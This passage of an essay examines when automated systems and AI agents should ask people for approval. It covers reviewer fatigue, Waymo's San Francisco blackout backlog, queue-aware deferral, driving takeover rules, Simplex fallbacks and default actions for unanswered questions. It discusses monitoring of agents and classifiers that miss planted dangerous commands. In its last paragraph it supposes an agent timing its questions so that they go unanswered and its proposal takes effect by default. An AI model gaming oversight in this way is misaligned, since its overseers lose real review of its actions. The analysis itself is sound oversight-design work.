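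Rare dangers are harder to catch, even for an alert reviewer. Suppose a command has an odd detail that is 20 times as common in dangerous commands as in safe ones. If 34 per cent of commands are dangerous, as in Wauters's game, the detail raises the chance of danger to about 91 per cent, and the player should refuse. If only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, the same detail raises the chance to about 2 per cent. A reviewer who has learned how rare dangers are will usually be right to dismiss the detail, and will usually do so.

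People also look less closely when harmful requests are rare. Reviewers who read carefully almost never find anything, so a quick glance seems to work just as well, and a reviewer who approves something harmful may never learn of it. This could explain why Anthropic's testers, who saw one planted command in a session and weren't warned, did so much worse than Wauters's players. But the players may also have done better because they were warned, or because they were volunteers trying to get a good score.

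Tiredness is a separate problem from the rarity of dangerous cases, because a break may restore a tired reader's attention but doesn't make those cases more common. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) cites a workload curve for radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of cancers they detected fell from 78 to 66 per cent over 100 continuous readings.

Unsettled cases are especially easy to miss because they can look routine. Suppose the refill agent sends every request to a pharmacist for approval, and the sixtieth comes from the customer who mentions she is pregnant. The agent has deferred the case to a person, but the pharmacist may approve it as quickly as the previous 59.

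### Fewer and more specific questions

Some evidence from medicine suggests that people pay more attention to alerts when a system issues them more selectively. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had screened out many unimportant drug-interaction alerts. Clinicians there accepted 40 per cent of the remaining alerts, about twice the share implied by O'Sullivan and colleagues' average. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre where acceptance improved after it cut its alerts by 75 per cent. Neither result shows whether patients were safer, and acceptance can rise simply because the remaining alerts are better.

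A simulation by Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, illustrates why asking about everything can be less safe than asking selectively. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes in the first *C* reviews, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20 per cent. After ℓ reviews, the reviewer's reliability is

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)).

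With *C* at 25 and 125 proposed actions, 57 per cent of the dangerous actions got through when the system sent everything to the reviewer, compared with 42 per cent when it sent 64 per cent of the actions. The best escalation rate is below 100 per cent because Turan assumed that reviewers tire in this way. The exact figures depend on an unusual set of actions, two-thirds of which were dangerous.

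Yan's experiment suggests that asking users fewer questions may help less than expected. The 113 participants, none with a software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participants. A third group chose in advance whether to allow, forbid or be asked about each of four types of action.

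| Who decides which actions need approval | Prompts per person | Prompts about excessive actions | Excessive actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: every action needs it | 18.0 | 7.0 | 59.6% |
| A model | 10.0 | 7.0 | 53.9% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 5.7 | 39.6% |

Participants who got fewer prompts did not block more of the excessive actions, even when most of their prompts were about those actions. Those who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about.

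Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so the study provides little evidence about relief from fatigue. A user might also welcome some of the excessive actions. In the group that decided on everything, 88 per cent approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Still, a company can't assume that people will use the time they save to read the remaining questions more carefully.

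More specific questions might also help by making problems easier to spot. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 incident reports, often because they showed a command but not its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that adds a short report of what a command changes. In one case, a routine database update also deleted three tables, and the report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The evidence so far is about approval by a model, not by people.

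The question itself should state the important fact. The command that players of Wauters's game missed most often had a familiar name but ran a script that sent data to an outside server. A log just above the prompt showed the script, yet 64.7 per cent approved the command. For the pregnant customer, the agent should therefore ask whether to supply a blood-pressure drug that may harm a fetus to a patient who has just reported a pregnancy, rather than just asking "Approve this refill?"

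### Plans before steps

Claude Code users rejected plans 13 times as often as permission prompts, which suggests that they read plans more closely. But a plan also gives them more to disagree with, including matters of taste, and nobody has planted dangerous steps in plans to measure how often users catch them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) recommends, as an idea for future studies to test, that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start. Gulati and colleagues found that supplying a missing goal helps most early in a task, which also supports this recommendation.

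Approving a plan can't settle questions that arise later. In HiL-Bench, agents could detect most of the gaps only after starting work. Similarly, a pharmacist could approve the refill agent's plan to "check the record, then supply the drug" without knowing that the flood evacuee has no accessible record. The agent would still need to ask when its search found nothing.

### Sorting by what people can undo

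An agent can ask fewer questions if it acts without asking when someone can reverse the result. In auto mode, Claude Code reads files and edits those inside the project without a classifier check, because a developer can review the edits and restore earlier versions. Most other actions go to the classifier, which can block them. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

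People already sort requests similarly. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6 per cent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. The approach also suits unsettled cases, because misreading an unclear instruction does little lasting damage if someone notices and can undo the action.

The sorting has to be accurate, though. Yan tested a language model that sorted software tools by their consequences. When a simulated user banned a type of action, the system failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools of that type. Sending the model's least confident decisions to a person cut this to 11 per cent, but raised the share of harmless tools that the system blocked or queried from 4 to 7 per cent. Reading data can also do permanent harm, because nobody can take back a disclosed secret. 61.7 per cent of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they would never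 give an agent access to sensitive data.

A company can also limit what the agent can reach. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval doesn't keep people safe but notes that the classifier still missed 11 per cent of the planted commands. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. The refill agent would then need fewer approvals but could do less of the pharmacist's work.

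### Checking in batches

Agents can also save up several steps for one review. A rough calculation shows how far apart the reviews should be. Suppose a review takes 10 seconds, each step has a 1 per cent chance of error, and an error spoils the later steps in the batch, which take 5 seconds each to redo. With *k* steps per batch, an error spoils about *k*/2 steps on average, so the cost per step in seconds is roughly

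10/*k* + 0.01 × 5 × *k*/2.

The time per step is lowest with a review every 20 steps, at 1 second, compared with about 10 seconds with a review after every step. If errors were four times as common, the best interval would be 10 steps.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a more detailed model of this kind and tested it on 48 people who supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. Checkpoints during the task reduced completion time by 13.54 per cent compared with a single check at the end, and 81 per cent of participants preferred them. The comparison didn't include approval of every step or measure how many dangerous actions people caught.

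Reviewing cases in batches works only if nothing irreversible happens while they wait. A pharmacist could check the day's blood-pressure refills together before the courier collects them, but the evacuee may need an anti-seizure drug within hours.

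## What happens when there are more cases than people to review them?

If a flood empties a town, hundreds of people without records may ask the refill agent for medicines on the same afternoon, and the agent will pass them all to the same few pharmacists. Each minute a pharmacist spends on a question makes everyone further back in the queue wait a minute longer. Waymo ran into this problem in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across the city.

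### The San Francisco blackout

Fortune reported that a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Waymo's cars had a rule to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that they could go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

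Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. Some signals were dark by noon, and the cars had little trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests rose far above their usual level and the answers slowed. A car that had sent a request about a dark signal stayed where it was until an answer came. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

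The filing lists 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, almost two for each car. Waymo points out that some had other causes, such as heavy traffic. Over 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to fetch the rest. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counted at least 63 of these retrievals. It also found that at least three cars had got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. City staff knew which cars most needed to move, but they had to wait too. The Voice of San Francisco reports that they called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold.

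Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software fault. He thought Waymo couldn't handle so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended service as soon as the cars had trouble. Waymo's later timeline largely supports this. The cars handled unlit traffic signals for hours, the trouble began when they requested more help than the staff could give, and Waymo suspended service almost an hour later.

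However, how often the cars requested confirmation was also a design choice. In the transcript of the California Public Utilities Commission's *Prehearing Conference* (2026), a lawyer for Waymo explained that the company had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, with a bias towards asking, and that they had worked in smaller outages. The rule for dark signals was clear, and the cars usually recognised the signals correctly, so many of the requests were probably unnecessary escalations. They did little harm as long as people answered within seconds.

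Other problems may have contributed. The blackout also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculated that the cars might have lost contact with the remote staff or rejected their advice, or that Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests when there were too many. Waymo blames the number of requests, but poor sorting could still have made the delays worse.

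### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

When a Waymo car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a remote worker, who replies with a fact or a suggestion, such as a path around an obstacle. The car remains in control and can reject the advice. The workers respond to requests from the whole fleet rather than watching particular cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). In February 2026, about 70 workers were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Other companies have similar arrangements. Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026) describes remote specialists who advise Aurora's driverless trucks about things like unusual road closures but cannot drive them.

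Interiano was replying to Senator Ed Markey, who had sent the same questions to several companies. Interiano also said that Waymo's cars request help even in some situations where they could confidently proceed, and that they resolve the vast majority of their requests before anyone answers. Waymo plans its staffing using trip projections and records of requests by city and time of day. Remote workers can take only the kinds of request they have passed a test for, so well under 70 may be available for a particular request.

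Whether one remote worker for every 43 cars is enough depends on how often the cars request help. None of the companies gave Markey that figure, Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports. Waymo treats it as a trade secret. Waymo gave the same reason when it first declined to tell the regulator how many cars had stalled in the blackout, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), but it published the number of stops three weeks later.

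### Why average staffing misleads

An example can show what we could learn from the missing figure. It uses Waymo's 70 remote workers and 3,000 cars, but all the other numbers are invented. Suppose each question takes 30 seconds to answer, so the 70 reviewers can answer 140 a minute. On an ordinary day, each car asks one question every two hours, so the fleet sends an average of 25 a minute and the reviewers are busy less than a fifth of the time. If the cars run into trouble independently, more than 50 questions arrive in a single minute only about twice a year. A manager who saw these records might well conclude that the company has too many reviewers.

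Then the lights go out, and each car sends a question every ten minutes. The fleet now sends 300 questions a minute, and the backlog at first grows by 160 a minute. The growth slows because a waiting car sends no new questions. About 1,000 cars are standing still after ten minutes, and the number eventually settles at 1,600. The other 1,400 cars then send 140 questions a minute, which is as many as the reviewers can clear, and each answer takes more than 11 minutes to arrive.

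Records from ordinary days don't help predict this, because the cars' troubles on those days were unrelated. A single flood or blackout can make thousands of cases novel at once, and so could a drug recall or a change in the law. Automation makes the effect stronger, because cars with the same software tend to hesitate in the same situations, while human drivers at a dark junction differ in how confident they are. The same is true of copies of a refill agent.

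### Letting the queue decide what to send

Chow's rule applies a fixed penalty each time a model asks a person, and later work on learning to defer mostly assumed that reviewers had unlimited time. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) make this penalty depend on how many cases are already waiting. They studied social networks. By the figures they cite, Facebook had 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or 4 million posts a month for each reviewer.

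In this model, the system provisionally keeps or removes each new post and decides whether to send it for review. Whenever a reviewer is free, the system chooses which waiting post to send them next. It can detect a post's type (features such as wording or format), but only a reviewer can determine whether that particular post is harmful.

Let *c* be the harm a post does in each period that it stays up, with a negative value if the post is worth keeping. Compared with a perfect decision, keeping the post has an average cost per period of E[max(*c*, 0)], and removing it has an average cost of E[max(−*c*, 0)]. The system provisionally chooses the cheaper option. Write *r*ₖ for that lower cost for posts of type *k*, and ℓₖ for the number of periods in which people view them. Leaving a post to the system's own judgment then costs *r*ₖℓₖ in total. The system sends it to a reviewer if

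β*r*ₖℓₖ ≥ *Q*ₖ,

where *Q*ₖ is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The weight β is 1/√(*K*ℓ), where *K* is the number of types and ℓ is the longest lifetime of any type.

Suppose there are two types of post, A and B, both with a lifetime of 5,000 periods, so β is 0.01. A harmful post has a *c* of 1 and a benign one has a *c* of −1. Type A posts are harmful half the time, so *r* is 0.5 and the left side of the rule is 25. Type B posts are harmful 95 per cent of the time. The system removes them, wrongly 5 per cent of the time, so *r* is 0.05 and the left side is 2.5. The system sends a type A post to reviewers unless more than 25 are already waiting, and a type B post unless more than two are already waiting.

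The algorithm balances the harm from unreviewed mistakes against the harm from delay. It doesn't need a forecast of how many posts will arrive or how many reviewers will be at work, because the length of the queue reflects both. When a reviewer is free, the algorithm picks the type of post with the longest queue, adjusted for how quickly people can review each type, and gives them the oldest post of that type.

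Lykouris and Weng use an example to show why simpler policies fail. One post arrives in every period, and a reviewer needs two periods on average to check it. The reviewer sits idle if the system sends nothing. If it sends everything, the queue grows so long that posts reach the end of their lifetime before they can be reviewed. A fixed threshold for sending posts does no better in the worst case, because all the posts may fall on the same side of it. With any of these policies, the average loss can exceed that of an ideal planner by an amount proportional to the posts' lifetime.

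Under their rule, the gap grows at most in proportion to √(*K*ℓ), apart from a smaller term. If posts last 100 times longer, the bound is only about ten times higher, whereas the simpler policies may do 100 times worse. The ideal planner knows all the arrivals and staffing in advance and gets every review instantly, but can move reviewers' time around only within short windows. Lykouris and Weng also prove that no fixed deterministic rule can guarantee a gap that grows more slowly than the square root of the lifetime.

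A robotaxi with a similar rule would have requested confirmation often at noon, when answers came quickly. By 5 p.m. it would have requested confirmation only for the intersections it was least sure about and treated the rest as four-way stops.

### Learning from a congested queue

Reviewers' decisions also train the system, so congestion delays its learning, and it learns nothing about posts that it never sends for review. Lykouris and Weng construct an example with texts, which are harmful half the time, and videos, which are harmful 95 per cent of the time but have much shorter lifetimes. The system starts with no data on videos. A common approach to learning is to estimate the value of reviewing uncertain types optimistically. Even then, the queue of videos stays shorter than the queue of texts, so reviewers never get to a video. The system never learns that videos are mostly harmful,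 and it keeps them all.

The remedy is a separate queue that holds only one post. If the system can't yet tell whether a type of post is harmful on average, and the queue is empty, a post of that type enters it and goes to the next available reviewer. The one-post limit keeps learning from using up the reviewers' time. With this addition, the algorithm's guarantee is nearly the same as before, except for an added loss from learning that shrinks as the system gains experience.

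Novel cases need such a reserved place because familiar cases usually outnumber them. Without one, the first evacuee's request might wait behind hundreds of borderline refills, although the pharmacist's decision on it would help with all the evacuees who follow. The reserved place works only if the system recognises that the request is a new type. If the system files it under "record missing, probably a typing error", it will treat the request as a type for which it already has plenty of data.

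The model also leaves out two dangers of a long queue. Reviewers may start to skim when hundreds of posts are waiting, but the model assumes they always discover the truth. Waiting cases can also create more work. This doesn't happen with posts, but it does with cars, and Smith noticed that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. For a fleet of cars, the harm from each extra question may therefore rise faster than the length of the queue.

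### Fewer questions, more reviewers or fewer cars

The invented fleet also lets us compare ways a company might respond to a surge. The table assumes that every ten minutes each moving car reaches a dark signal where its confidence is low, and it shows the numbers once they have settled.

| Measure | Cars standing still | Time to get an answer | Cars moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,600 | 11 minutes | 1,400 |
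| Twice as many reviewers | 200 | 43 seconds | 2,800 |
| Cars ask half as often | 200 | 86 seconds | 2,800 |
| One message settles nine questions in ten | 15 | 30 seconds | 2,985 |
| Only 1,300 cars in service | 60 | 30 seconds | 1,240 |

Giving one answer to a whole group of similar cases has the largest effect, and Waymo chose this remedy. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars enough context to cross dark junctions with fewer requests for help. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, as saying that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". An internal alert also goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. This alert is useful for detecting novelty, because a rise in requests across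 a fleet can reveal an event that no single car could recognise.

A single answer for a group of cases can be wrong for a case that doesn't belong in the group. During the San Francisco blackout, police officers directed traffic at some junctions, and a car that treated one of those as an ordinary four-way stop might ignore the officer. If the message is wrong, every car makes the same mistake. The message should therefore specify when it doesn't apply, and the cars should still escalate exceptions. In the pharmacy, a pharmacist with authority could decide once that a legible label will do in place of a record, and the agent would then escalate only the requests from evacuees without one.

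Ranking cases by their stakes helps even if it doesn't shorten the queue. Suppose 20 of the 1,600 stationary cars are blocking a fire station. Answering those 20 first delays the rest by about nine seconds. Waymo told the city's supervisors in March that it had created a triage system for operational problems. But a car may not detect that an ambulance two streets away needs its lane. City staff may know, so a company needs to answer their calls quickly to rank cases well. Smith points out that the best order may also depend on which car is trapping the others. And if urgent cases keep arriving, the least urgent may never get an answer.

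Bilal Mahmood, a city supervisor who helped organise the March hearing, called on Waymo to prepare a much larger workforce for emergencies. In the invented example, clearing 300 questions a minute would take 150 reviewers, while an ordinary day needs only 13. Instead of paying over a hundred people to wait for a blackout, a company could train staff who normally do other work. It would have to do this in advance, since remote workers need training and tests before they can answer live requests. Reserves also help when somebody deliberately floods a review queue to delay decisions.

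In the example, the 70 reviewers can support about 1,400 moving cars during the blackout, whether the company sends out 1,400 or 3,000. Capping the fleet at 1,400 would therefore keep just as many cars moving, and the other cars, more than half of the fleet, would no longer block the road. A permanent cap at that level would keep those cars out of service on every ordinary day to prepare for a rare event. A cap that changes with the queue wastes less of the fleet. Zoox describes a cap like this in its reply to Markey. The robotaxi company says it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, when necessary, reduces the number of available cars, brings in more staff or moves work to another centre.

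Suspending service is the most extreme cap, and it has to happen early. In the example, 1,000 cars are stuck within ten minutes, and they may need to cross more dark junctions to get home. Waymo took about 55 minutes from the start of the surge to suspend service. It told the supervisors that it had wanted to get passengers to their destinations, and that the utility's estimates of when the power would return had been too optimistic. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had called the company to ask for the cars' immediate removal, and The San Francisco Standard's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* (2025) raised the possibility that Waymo acted only in response to such requests. A company is less likely to hesitate if it decides in advance what queue length or rise in requests will trigger a suspension.

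Waymo's responses to storms in November 2026 suggest that it has become quicker to stop. On 18 November it paused its Bay Area service at around 11 a.m., after several cars had already caused traffic jams on flooded streets (Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded*). The company said that it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Five days later it stopped all service in San Francisco at 4 a.m., before the next storms arrived (Barmann (2026), in *Monday Morning Headlines*). Forecasts gave Waymo time to prepare for these storms, which it would not have for a fire at a substation.

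Suspension also works better for taxis than for some other services. Most passengers can find another way to travel, and parked cars don't create more cases for people to review. If the pharmacy switched off its refill agent during the flood, the evacuees would still need their medicines, and the pharmacists would have to handle all the routine refills as well.

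## What should a system do when there is no time to ask?

Even a reviewer with no queue needs time to notice a question, understand the situation and answer. A system can wait only as long as its fallback, or default action, would still work. Suppose the flood evacuee's next dose is due at 8 p.m., and it would take three hours to reach an emergency clinic and get a dose there. If the refill agent asks a pharmacist at 2 p.m., the pharmacist has three hours to answer, because without an answer by 5 p.m. the agent must send the evacuee to the clinic.

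A car may have only seconds to ask a person for help. Researchers have studied this problem closely in conditionally automated driving, where the car drives itself on certain roads and the person in the driver's seat may do something else but must take over when asked.

### Ten seconds on the motorway

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h. These systems may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. When a system reaches a situation it can't handle, it must alert the driver to take over and make the alert more insistent within four seconds. Meanwhile it keeps driving. It may slow down, but it generally may not stop unless something is in the way.

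If the driver doesn't respond, the system begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre". It turns on the hazard lights and stops the car in the safest place it can reach, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It must wait at least ten seconds after the first alert before it starts the manoeuvre, unless the car or the system has a severe failure. The driver can still take over while the car is slowing down, so the ten seconds are not the driver's deadline, though they are often described that way.

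If the system knows in advance that it will have to hand over control, for example at a motorway exit, it must ask early enough to stop before the exit even if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking at the normal limit, so the system has to ask at least 524 metres before the exit, or about 19 seconds before the car would come to a stop.

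Other events come without such notice. If a load falls off a truck 200 metres ahead, the car will reach it in less than six seconds at the same speed. The system must alert the driver as soon as it detects the problem, but it can't rely on a response. The regulation therefore makes the system responsible for avoiding foreseeable and preventable collisions, including during the handover.

The system must also check continually that the driver is available, using signs such as blinking and head movements. If it can't confirm this, it warns the driver, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it must ask the driver to take over. It can therefore detect that the driver is unable to respond before it urgently needs a response.

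### How quickly people take over, and how well

Ten seconds seems ample compared with the average takeover time. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies and found a mean of 2.72 seconds, though the averages in particular experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Holding a phone or another device added about 1.3 seconds. Drivers who had already taken over once in the experiment were about a second faster the next time, which matters for novel cases because a driver on a real road may not have had to take over for months.

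An average is a poor basis for a safety limit, because a few drivers take much longer than the rest. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes depend on these extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. The studies also left out drivers who never responded, and nearly all the studies used simulators. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested 26 people in situations that weren't urgent, the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, The Engineer reports.

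Britain's Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) describes a simulator study of 97 people who read, ate, played games or watched films until the car asked them to take over. Some took more than ten seconds. But the participants didn't know about the ten-second rule and were told to take over once they felt ready and safe, so they might have been faster in an emergency.

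Drivers who take over quickly don't necessarily drive well. In the British study, people rarely checked their mirrors after the alert, and those using phones often kept using them as they started to drive. Merat, Jamson and Lai (2014), in *Transition to manual*, found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady the car's position in its lane. A person can therefore respond half a minute before regaining their normal standard of control. Someone who approves an agent's action within three seconds may likewise have responded before understanding it.

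Asking drivers sooner to take over helps only up to a point. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and concluded that outcomes improve when drivers have more time than they need, but get worse if the request comes much too early. Drivers may then treat it as a false alarm. In a 2025 preprint of the same review, Liang and colleagues list studies that recommend giving drivers anything from 5 to 15 seconds. They propose that the system predict how long each driver will need and add a small margin.

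A driver's activity before a takeover may matter more than a few extra seconds of warning. Weaver and DeLucia (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*, combined 51 experiments and found that doing something else beforehand made takeovers worse, especially if it used the same abilities as driving, as reading uses the eyes. They found only weak evidence that shorter warnings made takeovers worse.

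### A simpler controller in reserve

When people can't respond in time, a simpler program can take over. Dalrymple and colleagues included such a backup in their designs for guaranteed safe AI. Control engineers have a well-developed version called the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues introduced in the 1990s. It lets a machine use a sophisticated controller that nobody can fully verify, as long as a simple, verified controller can still take over and keep the machine safe.

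The engineers first work out which states are recoverable. A state is recoverable if the simple controller, starting from there, can keep the machine safe despite any disturbance that the engineers have allowed for, such as a gust of wind. Call the set of these states *R*. The machine then repeats the following steps many times a second:

1. The complex controller proposes an action *u* for the current state *x*.
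2. A monitor predicts the next state, *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*), for every allowed disturbance *w*.
3. If all of these states are in *R*, the machine carries out the action.
4. If any of them is outside *R*, the simple controller takes over immediately.

The machine starts in a recoverable state. At each step, either the monitor has checked that the complex controller's action leads to another recoverable state, or the simple controller acts and keeps the machine in one. The machine therefore never leaves *R*, whatever the complex controller does.

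The switch has to come before there is visible trouble. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 60 metres from a closed lane. Its simple controller only brakes, at 4 metres per second squared, and would need 50 metres to stop the car. The complex controller has not detected the closure, and its next command is to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared for half a second. The car would then be 49.75 metres from the closure, travelling at 21 metres per second, and would need about 55 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to reject the command while the car still has 10 metres to spare.

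The main attraction of this design is that engineers don't have to verify the complex controller. They must still verify that the simple controller works from every state in *R*, that the monitor calculates *R* correctly and allows for its own delays, and that the switch works. In the example, the monitor also needs information about the closed lane from a map or a separate sensor. If it relies on the perception software that missed the cones, it will approve the acceleration.

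The proof also depends on the model of the machine. If ice halves the car's braking power, the car needs 100 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so it could no longer stop in time when the monitor classified it as recoverable. Engineers can assume icy roads all the time, but then the simple controller will often take over on dry ones.

The same check can determine how long a system may wait for a person. The system can keep waiting as long as its next step leaves the fallback available, and must start the fallback once the next step would not. The UN regulation applies this reasoning to motorway exits. Before changing a database, a software agent could similarly check that a working backup exists and that there is still time to restore it. But no equation defines which states are recoverable for a patient who may need one of several anti-seizure drugs.

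### Is stopping safe?

Many vehicle fallbacks stop the car, at the side of the road if possible. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reports that it then misclassified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over with the woman pinned underneath. A review that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that the manoeuvre dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

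The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the crash for the company. According to Carrier Management's (2024) summary of Exponent's report, the car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own location. Because of these errors, it drove on instead of making an emergency stop.

Pulling over after a collision is often sensible, because another vehicle may run into a car that stays in a traffic lane. But a fallback is for situations in which something has already gone wrong, so it shouldn't depend on the car classifying the crash correctly. Cruise's rules did depend on that, since a correct classification would have led to an emergency stop, so the car's perception was not the only problem. The car had already stopped, and it could have stayed there and requested that a remote worker look through its cameras. A few seconds'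 delay would have added little risk compared with moving.

A rule never to move after a collision would have protected this woman, but it would fail if the car came to rest on a railway crossing or blocked an ambulance, as Waymo's waiting cars did during the San Francisco blackout. The UN regulation can rely on stopping the car partly because it restricts its systems to roads without pedestrians, and even on those roads a stopped car endangers the traffic behind it.

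Like any other rule, a fallback can therefore be applied in a case its developers did not foresee. Developers should write down what each fallback assumes, such as "nobody is under the car", and have the system check those assumptions as far as it can. They should also test fallbacks with faulty sensor data. Even then, in some cases moving and staying put could both be disastrous, and the car can't determine which is worse.

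### Ways to buy time

A system can sometimes create time for a decision by pausing the activity around it. Stock exchanges do this with trading halts. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent, unless it is late in the day. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. The pause gives people time to find out whether prices reflect real news or a chain reaction among automated orders.

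Even a very short halt may help. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused trading in a major share-index contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. The pause was too short for anyone to investigate the crash, but it interrupted the run of sales and gave buyers time to return.

A halt can also make matters worse, as China's experience in January 2016 shows. Under a new rule, a 5 per cent fall in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. The rule closed the market early on two of its first four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the authorities then suspended the rule. Critics argued that as prices approached a limit, investors hurried to sell before they were locked in. Prices might have fallen sharply anyway, but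 the two limits were so close together that people had little chance to use the pause before the market closed for the day.

A trading halt works because trades can be delayed. A company could similarly hold outgoing payments when its agents start making unusual ones, but pausing a system doesn't remove an evacuee's need for medicine or stop a moving car.

An agent can also do the reversible parts of a task while it waits for an answer. If packing the evacuee's medicine takes an hour, the refill agent can have staff pack the most likely order while a pharmacist considers the case, and return the tablets to the shelf if the answer is no. This gives the pharmacist an extra hour to decide. The order of the steps matters. The agents that cancelled a customer's flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions were contradictory should have checked the new booking first.

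People with authority can also make some decisions in advance. Many US states let pharmacists dispense a few days' supply of an essential medicine in an emergency without a new prescription. The pharmacy company could authorise its agent to release three days' supply of a listed drug, once per customer, during a declared disaster if the customer has a legible label and no pharmacist has answered by a set time. Such limits are useful because advance permission is another rule, and some cases won't clearly fit it, such as a label that is only partly readable. Capping the quantity limits the harm from a wrong decision, though for some drugs even one wrong dose is dangerous.

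### When silence counts as permission

Someone also has to decide what happens if a question gets no answer. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a standard format for messages between people and AI agents at work. It includes a short question called a "whisper", which comes with a fixed set of possible answers, a deadline and a default that applies if nobody replies. In one example, a customer with two open orders mentions cancelling only one, and the agent asks a member of staff to resolve the ambiguity. The protocol is still a draft, and its designers say it needs trials in real organisations.

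A default action for unanswered questions keeps the agent from getting stuck and lets people know beforehand what will happen if they don't reply. But when nobody replies, no human has judged the case. Suppose the agent would decide 22 per cent of difficult cases wrongly and a pharmacist would decide 2 per cent wrongly. If 30 per cent of the questions go unanswered and the agent then follows its best guess, the overall error rate is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 22, or 8 per cent. More than four-fifths of those errors come from the unanswered questions. A company that counted all the cases as "reviewed by a pharmacist" would badly overestimate the system's safety.

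Silence is weak evidence of consent, because people may be asleep or busy, or may never have received the message. It can reasonably count as permission if someone with authority has agreed to that arrangement, the question reached a person who was able to answer, and the action does little harm or is easy to undo. Drafting a reply to a customer meets the last condition, but deleting the customer's account does not, so the agent should wait until someone approves the deletion.

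Treating silence as a refusal isn't always safer. The evacuee may have a seizure while the agent waits for permission that never comes. The default should be the least harmful option available, such as sending the evacuee to the clinic, rather than automatically doing what the agent proposed or doing nothing. If every option could do serious harm, the company should arrange for the question to reach a second reviewer well before the deadline.

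Defaults can also give agents a bad incentive. An agent that is rewarded for finishing tasks and allowed to proceed when nobody answers could learn to send its questions late at night or with very short deadlines. The company should set the deadlines and defaults itself, and check whether some kinds of question go unanswered unusually often.

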